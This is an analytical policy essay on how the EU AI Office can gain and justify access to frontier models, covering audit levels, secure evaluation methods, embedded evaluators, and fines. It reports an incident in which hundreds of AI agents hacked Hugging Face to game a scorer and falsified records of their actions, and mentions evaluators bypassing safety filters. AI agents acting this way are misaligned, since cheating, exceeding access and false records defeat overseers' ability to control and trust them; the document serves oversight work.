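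Computing records can help reveal undisclosed models. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records of training, testing and customer use add up to only 60 million, the regulator should ask about the other 12 million. Inspectors can find this gap without seeing any weights and use it to decide where to look. It isn't proof of a secret training run, because the chips may have been idle or broken.

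The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much an investigation can depend on internal records. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while its agents carried it out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining its records.

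The evidence from the attack on Hugging Face included more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. These records showed that roughly 700 agents had taken part. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) contrasts that number with one or two agents. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on their assigned tasks. Later API tests could not have counted the agents or recovered what they wrote.

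Internal records can also be misleading. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified records of some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Investigators should therefore compare logs from several systems, including some that the agents couldn't alter. They also need a way to read so much material. METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", so people should check the most important findings against the original records.

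OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and could redact non-public information from the report. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, lists further exclusions in a summary with the same title, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the security breach. METR also couldn't query the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. Readers discussing the investigation on the forum LessWrong criticised these limits, and one called for access like that of official accident investigators. The criticism is fair, though OpenAI provided more data when METR pointed out gaps. METR had planned two days on site but made three visits. A regulator should allow for such follow-up requests in its access decision.

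OpenAI says in its report that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the incident. METR did not check the report's claims. A regulator could test this claim by running the safeguards on the saved transcripts and seeing when they raised an alarm. It would need the monitoring software and the logs, but not the weights of the model that carried out the attack.

### Why one model can mislead about a company

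Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company properly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A company may have many models in use, including internal versions and tools with broader permissions than the public product. An accurate report on its best-known model may not cover the most dangerous one.

Greenblatt says the evidence links only about 5% of the activity in the July incident to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the main model involved was an internal one. A regulator that examined only GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed most of the problem.

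The same model can also become riskier when a company gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or connects it to other systems. Brundage and colleagues add that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out when software splits the request into harmless-looking steps.

They conclude that auditors should focus on the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. This makes sense for an auditor the company has hired to judge its overall safety. It is harder to justify for a regulator investigating a complaint about one filter, because a company-wide audit would expose far more than the complaint requires. In the EU, Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model, which is different from auditing a company.

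A reasonable compromise is to ask first for a list of the provider's models, public and internal, with their permissions and safeguards. The AI Office could probably request this under Article 91. It could then check the list against computing records or staff interviews, and limit its conclusions to the models it has examined.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the previous one.

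| Level | Access it assumes | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | API access to several model versions, chain of thought, output scores, filters that can be switched off, and limited internal information, usually for a few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures in safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
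| AAL-2: moderate | Grey-box access to important systems, samples of logs and training data, computing records, decision records and staff interviews, over months | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision, over several years | Most concealment; significant safety gaps; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
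| AAL-4: very high | Tamper-evident records across the infrastructure, inspection of weights and hardware, several independent audit teams and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs and hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography |

Each level also depends on assumptions. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company at its word. At AAL-2, they assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

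In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but they estimated that the two levels might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if companies and funders invested soon.

The levels are useful for checking what an auditor may claim. After a three-week API test, an evaluator can report that it found no evidence of a dangerous ability, but it can't rule out a secret model. The levels are less useful as steps for a regulator to follow. METR saw far more detailed records of the July attack than an AAL-1 audit requires, but it had only six days on site and OpenAI set the scope, so its work doesn't fit neatly into any level. A regulator investigating an incident may also need a combination the levels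 don't describe, such as complete logs for one week without any white-box access.

### Matching the access to the question

The table below gives a starting point for common questions. Each request should also name the model version and the period it covers. Answering these questions does not usually require the regulator to keep a copy of the weights.

| Regulatory question | Least intrusive access likely to be enough | What to request if doubts remain |
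|---|---|---|
| Does the public product refuse dangerous requests? | API tests with the normal safeguards on | Filter code and settings |
| Does the model have a suppressed ability? | Fine-tuning on the provider's computers | Gradients and internal states |
| Does the model recognise tests without writing this down? | Realistic tests and supervised reading of internal states | Fine-tuning, or samples of real use for comparison |
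| Does the service treat the regulator's requests differently? | The same questions from ordinary accounts | Routing rules, settings and request logs |
| What does a filter block, and for whom? | The filter's code and settings | Records of earlier versions, and a supervised test of the running filter |
| Does the provider train against the chain of thought? | A formal written answer | The relevant training code and run records |
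| Did the provider train on a particular work? | A supervised search of the training data | Collection records and direct access to the relevant data |
| Is a high-risk system's training data good enough? | Documentation and a random sample | A search of the whole dataset |
| Does the company have undisclosed models? | A list of models and summary computing records | Detailed logs and an on-site inspection |
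| Could someone steal the weights? | Security documents and access records | A supervised attempt to break in |
| What did an AI agent do during an incident? | Logs and transcripts for the period | Records from other systems and staff interviews |
| Would the same incident happen again? | A test of the new safeguards on saved transcripts | A rerun with the same model in a sealed environment at the provider |

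## Protecting secrets and security during deep access

How intrusive a deep test is depends largely on where it takes place and what the regulator leaves with. Suppose the AI Office has decided to fine-tune the model that mostly refused questions about dangerous viruses. It could work through a remote interface, work at the provider's offices, use hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other, ask the provider to run the test, or demand a copy of the weights. These options might all produce the same score, but they expose very different amounts of confidential information and require the Office to take different things on trust.

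### White-box tests through a controlled interface

A controlled interface lets evaluators send instructions as well as questions to the provider's servers. The AI Office might upload 500 virology questions with correct answers, have the server train a temporary copy of the model on them, and then test that copy. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the Office receives answers and scores.

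Those scores can still reveal details of the model's design. A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its last internal state by a fixed matrix. If that state consists of 8,000 numbers, the lists of scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways, even if each list has 100,000 entries. Someone who collects more than 8,000 complete lists can therefore work out the size of the internal state. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Carlini and others that recovered such details from output probabilities. For a multiple-choice test, the provider can prevent this by returning scores only for the letters A to D.

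Internal states also take up a lot of space. In a model with 100 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, every token produces 1.6 megabytes. A million tokens produce 1.6 terabytes, which is more than the weights of the trillion-weight model described above. A provider that limits outgoing traffic to prevent theft would have to block such an export too. Evaluators should therefore train their classifiers on the provider's servers and take away only the readings.

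The AI Office has to trust that the interface is connected to the right model and accurately reports what happens inside it. It can check part of this by first loading an open model, whose internal states it can compute itself, and comparing the results. A match shows that the interface works, but not that the provider later loads the correct closed model. The main practical obstacle is staffing. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may have few people who can build such safeguards, and that those people may be busy.

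### Working on the provider's machines

Evaluators who work at the provider's offices can use its ordinary research tools, so nobody has to build an interface first. They leave with notes, scores and perhaps some transcripts. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, escorts, personnel screening, records of every file a visitor opens, and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices.

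The regulator has to trust machines that the provider controls. The provider could read draft findings that inspectors write on its laptops, or give them a different model to inspect. To reduce the first risk, inspectors could write their notes on their own offline computer. A lawyer for the provider could then check outgoing files for code and weights but could not change the conclusions. The virtual data room in the Meta case gave the company's lawyers a similar role.

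On-site work is time-consuming but feasible. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's latest assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and included about fifteen interviews. The AI Office, with about 40 people working on AI safety, could manage several such projects a year but not one for every model.

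### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The processor can sign a statement of exactly which program is running inside. Once both sides have checked that statement, the provider sends its weights and the AI Office sends its questions, both encrypted. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the result both sides agreed to release, so neither side sees what the other sent.

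Both sides then have to trust the chip maker and the program. The signed statement identifies the software, but it doesn't prove that the weights are the ones the public uses. Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needed access to the server itself, which a provider has if the enclave is in its data centre. If the enclave is at the regulator, the regulator's staff could have that access, which puts the provider's secrets at risk.

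Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves will need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. All parties still have to be online at the same time. Enclaves also suit a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, because an evaluator who wants to follow up on an odd result may need both sides to approve a new program.

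### Tests that the provider runs

The regulator can also write the test and have the provider run it. Only the answers leave the provider, so this exposes less than any other arrangement. But the regulator has to trust that the provider used the right model, ran every question and returned every answer. The provider also sees the questions, which makes them less useful next time.

Spot checks help inspectors detect replaced answers. Suppose the provider returns 1,000 answers and has secretly replaced 50 of them. If inspectors choose 60 questions at random and watch the provider run them again, they will include at least one replaced answer more than 95% of the time. They can recognise it only if the model's answers are repeatable, so the provider has to switch off the randomness with which models usually choose words. Spot checks won't reveal that the provider substituted another model for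 both the original run and the rerun.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually close that gap. A provider would first commit to specific weights, then prove mathematically that those weights produced the result, without revealing them. Charnock and colleagues include these proofs among the tools that probably still need to become more efficient.

### Custody of the weights

If the AI Office has its own copy of the weights, it only has to trust that they are the right ones, which it can partly check with a hash, and that it has the right software to run them. But everything that makes the model valuable or dangerous then leaves the provider. The Office also has to protect its copy from hackers working for governments, and nobody can prove afterwards that it deleted every copy.

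The copy also has to be transferred. Article 14 of the implementing regulation makes digital transmission the default for documents and "any other information". It allows hand delivery of documents only in exceptional circumstances, when digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult. If weights count as information under this article, they would normally be sent over a network, even if a courier with an encrypted disk were safer.

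A regulator that only wants to repeat a test later doesn't need custody of the model. It can order the provider to keep a sealed copy and can hold the copy's hash itself. Custody is easier to defend if the regulator has evidence that the provider has tampered with tests, or if the provider may soon close or stop cooperating.

### What evaluators and regulators have leaked so far

No regulator or safety evaluator is publicly known to have leaked the weights of a frontier model. This is weak reassurance, because hardly any of them have held such weights.

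But models have leaked after companies shared them with other outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Both companies had chosen the recipients, and in Mistral's case one careless or overenthusiastic person was enough to cause a leak.

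Regulators have lost other secrets. In 2016 hackers stole unpublished company results from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which later alleged that traders had made at least $4.1 million from them. In 2020 hackers took documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's covid vaccine from the European Medicines Agency and put some online, after altering some of the correspondence. Model weights would attract at least as much interest, and a thief could use them immediately.

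Leaks between competitors are harder to detect, because an expert can remember that a training method worked without copying a file. METR, for example, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI this year. There is no public evidence that it passed anything on, and it has publicly described how it protects confidential information. But the companies take the risk seriously. Anthropic told METR that its redactions in November were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

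Deep access can also expose safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to safety filters may learn how to get around them, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to prepare a cyberattack. In one 2026 exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Until the company fixes such flaws, attackers could use the findings almost as instructions. OpenAI therefore asks for time to fix problems before publication in its principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is reasonable if it has an end date, since a company could otherwise postpone bad news by fixing problems slowly.

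### EU rules for independent experts

Article 3 of the implementing regulation sets conditions for the outside experts whom the AI Office appoints. When the European Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier appointment as an evaluator. It must also consider contracts with the provider under evaluation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months, though no contract automatically excludes an expert. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout.

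That flexibility matters because the most experienced evaluators already have agreements with AI companies. METR and Apollo Research would have to explain their work at OpenAI. A strict 12-month ban would leave the AI Office with very few people who have examined a frontier model from the inside.

In the Future of Life Institute's comments on the draft, Uuk noted that the European Medicines Agency considers experts' industry jobs from the past three years, and that the EU's food safety agency asks them to declare interests from the past five. He wanted the Commission to consider research funding and gifts of computing access too, and to bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation. But because so few people are qualified, he proposed that past industry ties should not count against anyone until 2 August 2028. The final text requires the declaration of interests that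 Uuk had asked for and lets the Commission dismiss an expert who loses their independence. It does not bar experts from joining a provider afterwards.

Industry worried more about leaks. In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe objected that the same expert could evaluate competing providers. It also wanted the Commission to verify experts' security and impose strict deletion rules when their contracts end.

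The final regulation doesn't stop an expert from working on rival models. The Commission must "take into account and assess" whether an expert has security protocols in place, and the expert must commit to maintaining them. Article 3 doesn't mention deletion, but it subjects experts to Article 78(2) of the AI Act, which requires effective cybersecurity and the deletion of data that is no longer needed. CCIA Europe therefore got more of what it wanted than Article 3 first appears to give. Experts also have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials, which continues after their work ends.

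A provider can submit "reasoned observations" about an expert, for example if the expert used to advise a competitor, but it can't veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The dismissal clause refers to observations under paragraph 4, but they are in paragraph 5. This looks like a drafting error, which a court would probably disregard.

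### The dispute over switching off logs

Under Article 2(3), the Commission can require a provider to disable logs that could track the Commission's access to a model. This is an unusual demand because providers normally record every connection to their most sensitive systems.

CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the power. It said the draft would allow the Commission to have logging disabled and removed, and argued that this conflicted with Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Switching off logs might also breach rules that data protection authorities or financial regulators enforce. CCIA Europe thought controlled test environments could keep the evaluation confidential without affecting the logs.

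Uuk called the same power "welcome and proportionate", because a provider that can follow the Commission's tests might adapt its model to them.

The final text mentions only disabling logs, and only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. Under that wording, the Commission could sensibly have the provider stop recording prompts, answers and fine-tuning data, which reveal the test, but keep recording who connected, when, and how much data left its systems, which mostly don't. Uuk's argument justifies disabling the content logs. CCIA Europe's argument is much stronger for the connection and data-transfer logs, especially with white-box access, because a thief with an inspector's password could otherwise get in unmonitored.

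A provider can also cite the word "necessary" to propose an alternative to turning off its logs. If an enclave would hide the questions just as well, the Commission would struggle to explain why the logs still had to be off. Where they do have to be off, the provider could keep a full record encrypted with a key that only the Commission holds, so that both sides could open it together if they later disagreed about what the inspectors had done.

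### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The arrangements that followed are voluntary, but they are the best available guide to deep access in practice.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive internal access. The company said it can't publish some safety-relevant information because it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six team members' equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal systems on almost the same terms as the company's own risk assessors.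 Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

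Earlier projects had gone more smoothly. When METR (2025) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it saw both the full and the redacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text. The difference probably has more to do with the subject of the November assessment than with any new secrecy at Anthropic. That assessment concerned how fast the company was improving its models, which a competitor would like to know.

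The lack of a veto seems to have mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with a veto might have been tempted to stop METR from publishing that second judgment.

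OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors, each with a defined subject. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study model internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares its role to contract work.

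Two organisations published their terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records, and monitoring systems | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
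| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected the work |

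Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

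OpenAI's approach of giving each visitor only the access their task requires is standard security practice, and it limits what any one visitor could leak. The drawback is that OpenAI decides what the task requires. Von Arx points out that staff in interviews tell evaluators what they have missed. Evaluators can't request a document they don't know exists. A regulator can keep access narrow and avoid much of this problem by setting the limits itself and widening them when it finds a gap.

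The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. The main model in the July attack on Hugging Face was internal, so a similar rule would have kept the most important findings from the public. Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing, but the committee belongs to the organisation being examined.

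Regulators need different redaction terms from METR and Transluce. Those two write for the public, so a provider has a fair reason to remove its secrets from what they publish. A regulator has to justify its decisions with evidence, and it can protect secrets by keeping them out of its public report. If the provider could redact the regulator's file, the AI Office might know that a model was dangerous but be unable to prove it in court.

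Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a more basic criticism. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has. The AI Office's experts could easily have similar ties, since they come from the same small field. However, a provider can't simply end their access when it dislikes the findings, although it can challenge an access decision.

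## A worked decision to escalate, and what follows a refusal

Suppose the AI Office has now tested the virus model through a well-equipped API, using a version that doesn't refuse, and has found nothing dangerous. The provider says it trained the dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Office can accept the result or demand to fine-tune the model on the provider's computers. The case and its figures are invented, because nobody knows how often either test would find such an ability in a frontier model, but the arithmetic still shows which unknowns matter most.

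### From a clean result to a decision

| Assumption | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, before any test, that the model has a dangerous ability the provider hasn't declared | p | 10% |
| Chance that the API test finds the ability if it is there | s | 60% |
| Chance that the API test raises a false alarm if it isn't | a | 5% |
| Chance that fine-tuning finds the ability if it is there | d | 90% |
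| Chance that fine-tuning raises a false alarm if it isn't | f | 5% |
| Cost of access, including the expected cost of a leak | C | €5 million |
| Cost of each false alarm, such as a delayed release | F | €20 million |

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. A hundred have the ability, and the API test misses 40 of them. The other 900 don't have it, and the test correctly clears 855. So 895 models get a clean result, and 40 of those are dangerous. The chance that a model with a clean result has the ability, q, is therefore:

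q = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a)] = 0.04 ÷ 0.895 = 4.5%

Fine-tuning would catch the ability with probability q × d, or 4.0%. It would cost €5 million whatever the result. It would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the 95.5% of cases where the ability is absent, which adds an expected €0.96 million. If H is the harm that catching the ability would avert, escalation pays when:

q × d × H > C + (1 − q) × f × F

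H > €5.96 million ÷ 0.0402, or about €148 million

Now suppose the API test had found the ability in 95% of the models that have it. Five of the 860 models with clean results would then have the ability, or 0.58%. Fine-tuning a model with a clean result would have a 0.52% chance of finding the ability, at an expected cost of €5.99 million. The threshold would rise to about €1.15 billion, nearly eight times as high.

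The starting estimate matters just as much. With the original API test, the threshold is about €1.57 billion if that estimate is 1% and about €43 million if it is 30%. The Office should therefore be able to explain how it chose 10%. For example, it could count how many comparable models turned out to have abilities that their providers said they had removed.

A positive result from fine-tuning wouldn't be conclusive either. Among the 895 models with clean API results, fine-tuning would correctly flag 36 and wrongly flag about 43. More than half of the flags would be wrong, so the Office should confirm a positive result before it restricts anything.

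### What the sums assume

The most important assumption is that the two tests fail independently. Multiplying 4.5% by 90% only works if fine-tuning is as likely to reveal the abilities that the API test missed as it is to reveal the rest. It may be less likely to. For instance, if the evaluators use the same virology questions in both tests, both will miss any abilities those questions don't cover.

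In this case, wrongly assuming that the two tests' misses are independent would cause only a modest error, provided the 90% is right. Fine-tuning misses ten of the 100 dangerous models. At worst, all ten are among the 40 that the API test also missed, so fine-tuning catches 30 of those 40 and the threshold rises to about €178 million. At best, it catches all 40 and the threshold falls to about €133 million. Independence matters more when the API test is better. With the better API test, only five dangerous models get through, and fine-tuning could miss all five. It would then catch none of the models the API test missed, and no amount of harm would justify using it.

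The 90% figure is doubtful because researchers usually measure such rates on abilities or faults they planted themselves. If fine-tuning found only half of what the API test missed, the threshold would be roughly €270 million.

Better estimates are possible in principle. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied an auditor's model access, number of queries and computing power together and measured how well the audit worked at each combination. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor was estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in an answer to a different question. For detecting lies by four language models, seeing one layer of internal states gave most of the benefit of access, and more access didn't always help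 with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

The first two tasks used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. For the last two tasks, Goyal and colleagues also report a score that averages over every possible threshold for raising an alarm, but the formula above needs detection and false alarm rates at one threshold. This difference can change a decision. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives the example of a team that screens a million cases a month but can review only 5,000. The model with the better average score caught 562 of the cases the team was looking for, and the other caught 603.

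The work by Goyal and colleagues also suggests comparing escalation with more API testing, not just with stopping. Suppose a second API test cost €0.5 million and had the same 60% and 5% rates. If it failed independently of the first, it would pay when the harm exceeded about €54 million. Going straight to fine-tuning would then be better only when the harm exceeded about €336 million, because the extra €4.5 million would raise the chance of detection by just 1.3 percentage points. But if the second test used the same methods, it would probably miss the same models and waste the money. The Office would have to make this argument here, since it suspects that no prompt can bring the knowledge out.

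### Pricing harms and leaks

Nobody can say with much confidence whether catching the ability would avert €148 million of harm. If an undetected ability had a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that cost €150 billion, removing that risk would be worth €150 million, and the Office should escalate. If the chance were one in two thousand, the value would halve and the Office shouldn't escalate, but no expert can tell those two probabilities apart. Catching the ability would also avert less harm if the provider can't fix the problem, or if other available models have the same ability.

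Audit costs are easier to check. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next level might cost $1 million or more, and the highest two might cost several million dollars a year. A few weeks of fine-tuning at the provider's offices is probably closest to the second level, so about €1 million of the €5 million would pay for the work and the other €4 million would cover the expected cost of a leak.

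That €4 million could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €4 billion. Without the €4 million, the threshold would be about €49 million. If a leak would cost €40 billion instead, the threshold would exceed €1 billion. The Office should therefore focus less on the evaluators' fees than on where they work and what material they take with them.

A leak does the most damage to the public if the model is dangerous, but that is also when detecting the danger is most valuable. With a 90% detection rate and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak, a leaked dangerous model would have to do 900 times as much harm as an undetected one before the expected harm from a leak matched the expected harm prevented by the test. So for a short test on the provider's premises, the main risk from a leak is probably commercial loss to the provider. The provider also bears most of the loss from a false alarm,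 and a regulator that bears neither loss may be tempted to underestimate both.

### The reasons the AI Office would give

The Office shouldn't put the €148 million in its decision, because it couldn't defend the inputs in court. But working through the sums would help it draft its reasons. Following the checklist given earlier for access decisions, an outline might read:

1. **Basis and purpose.** The AI Office is investigating a systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b), namely whether the model can help someone make a dangerous virus.
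2. **Grounds.** The provider says it removed the relevant knowledge through training. In published experiments, fine-tuning recovered such knowledge after prompts had failed to.
3. **Open question.** In 20,000 attempts through the API, the model gave no dangerous answer. This result doesn't show whether the knowledge is absent or suppressed.
4. **Access.** The provider will let the Office's evaluators fine-tune the named version on the provider's computers for 25 working days, and will supply its fine-tuning code.
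5. **Lighter options.** More API questions would leave the same doubt. The provider's own fine-tuning results, which the Office requested and reviewed, concern an earlier version.
6. **Safeguards.** Only named evaluators will take part. They will test only virology, and will take away scores and agreed transcripts but no weights.
7. **Deadline and fines.** The provider must give access within 15 working days. If it doesn't, the Commission may fine it under Article 101.

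The second item is the weakest, because it would apply to any provider that made the same claim. The Office would have a stronger case if it could add evidence specific to this model, such as missing records of the training that supposedly removed the knowledge. The fifth item probably matters most to a judge, who would want to know why the Office didn't simply ask for up-to-date results.

### Fines and the time they take

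As of early December 2026, none of what follows had happened with an access decision.

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a provider that needs more time can make a reasoned request before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the request is well supported and whether the delay would harm the investigation. It has little reason to refuse if engineers need another week to set up a secure room, but strong reason to refuse if the provider wants to wait until after the model's release.

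According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to consider how serious the failure was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

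Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider has at least 21 days to respond. Its reply can't exceed 50 pages plus annexes, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. The draft allowed as little as 14 days. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. Three weeks seems enough if the only issue is whether the provider gave access, but short if the provider also has to show that the demand was technically unreasonable.

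The provider can't easily avoid a fine by delaying. The Commission has five years to impose one, and if the refusal is continuing, that period starts only when the refusal ends. A request for access or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court.

Paying the fine doesn't give the Office access, and Article 92 doesn't allow it to enter the provider's premises by force. A provider that valued its secrecy at more than €300 million might prefer to pay. The Commission's best response is to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which the European Commission's *Article 93* page says it can do where this is "necessary and appropriate". Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring that request too. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated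 concern, so a provider can prevent such a request by blocking the evaluation.

### Interim measures

All this could take months, and the provider might release the model in the meantime. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

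CCIA Europe argued that this power exceeds the AI Act, which it said allows such measures only against AI systems, not the underlying models. It also complained that providers had no right to be heard first. Uuk strongly supported the power because failures in a model can spread quickly to the many products built on it. He wanted the Commission to be able to use it after proceedings had opened as well, and the text to confirm that it covers models already on sale. The final version follows neither CCIA Europe nor Uuk.

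CCIA Europe has the better argument about the legal basis. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and a power to ban a product before those proceedings begin doesn't seem to be either. In the Digital Services Act, legislators put the equivalent power in the law itself. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request the restriction of a model, so Article 5(3) only adds a faster procedure. But an order based on a provisional finding differs from a request under Article 93, and a court may well decide that the difference is too large to introduce through an implementing regulation.

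The complaint about hearings is weaker. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, model providers should have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. These include a hearing before a decision or, in urgent cases, after it. Since interim measures are urgent by definition, a provider would often get its hearing only after the ban.

In the virus case, the refusal would probably count as the infringement, because the Act obliges providers to give the access requested. The serious risk would be harder to show. The Office has only a clean API test and a general doubt about whether training removes knowledge, which are weak grounds for keeping a model off the market. The Commission would also have to act before opening proceedings, since Article 5(3) doesn't apply afterwards.

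### Daily penalties

A daily penalty would put more pressure on a provider that keeps refusing, but it is unclear whether the Commission can impose one. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rule on setting the amount, but the paragraph that creates the power refers only to fines. The implementing regulation includes such penalties in its rules on time limits. Uuk pointed out that neither text gives the grounds, the procedure or a maximum, and asked the Commission to fill the gap, but the final regulation does not fill it.

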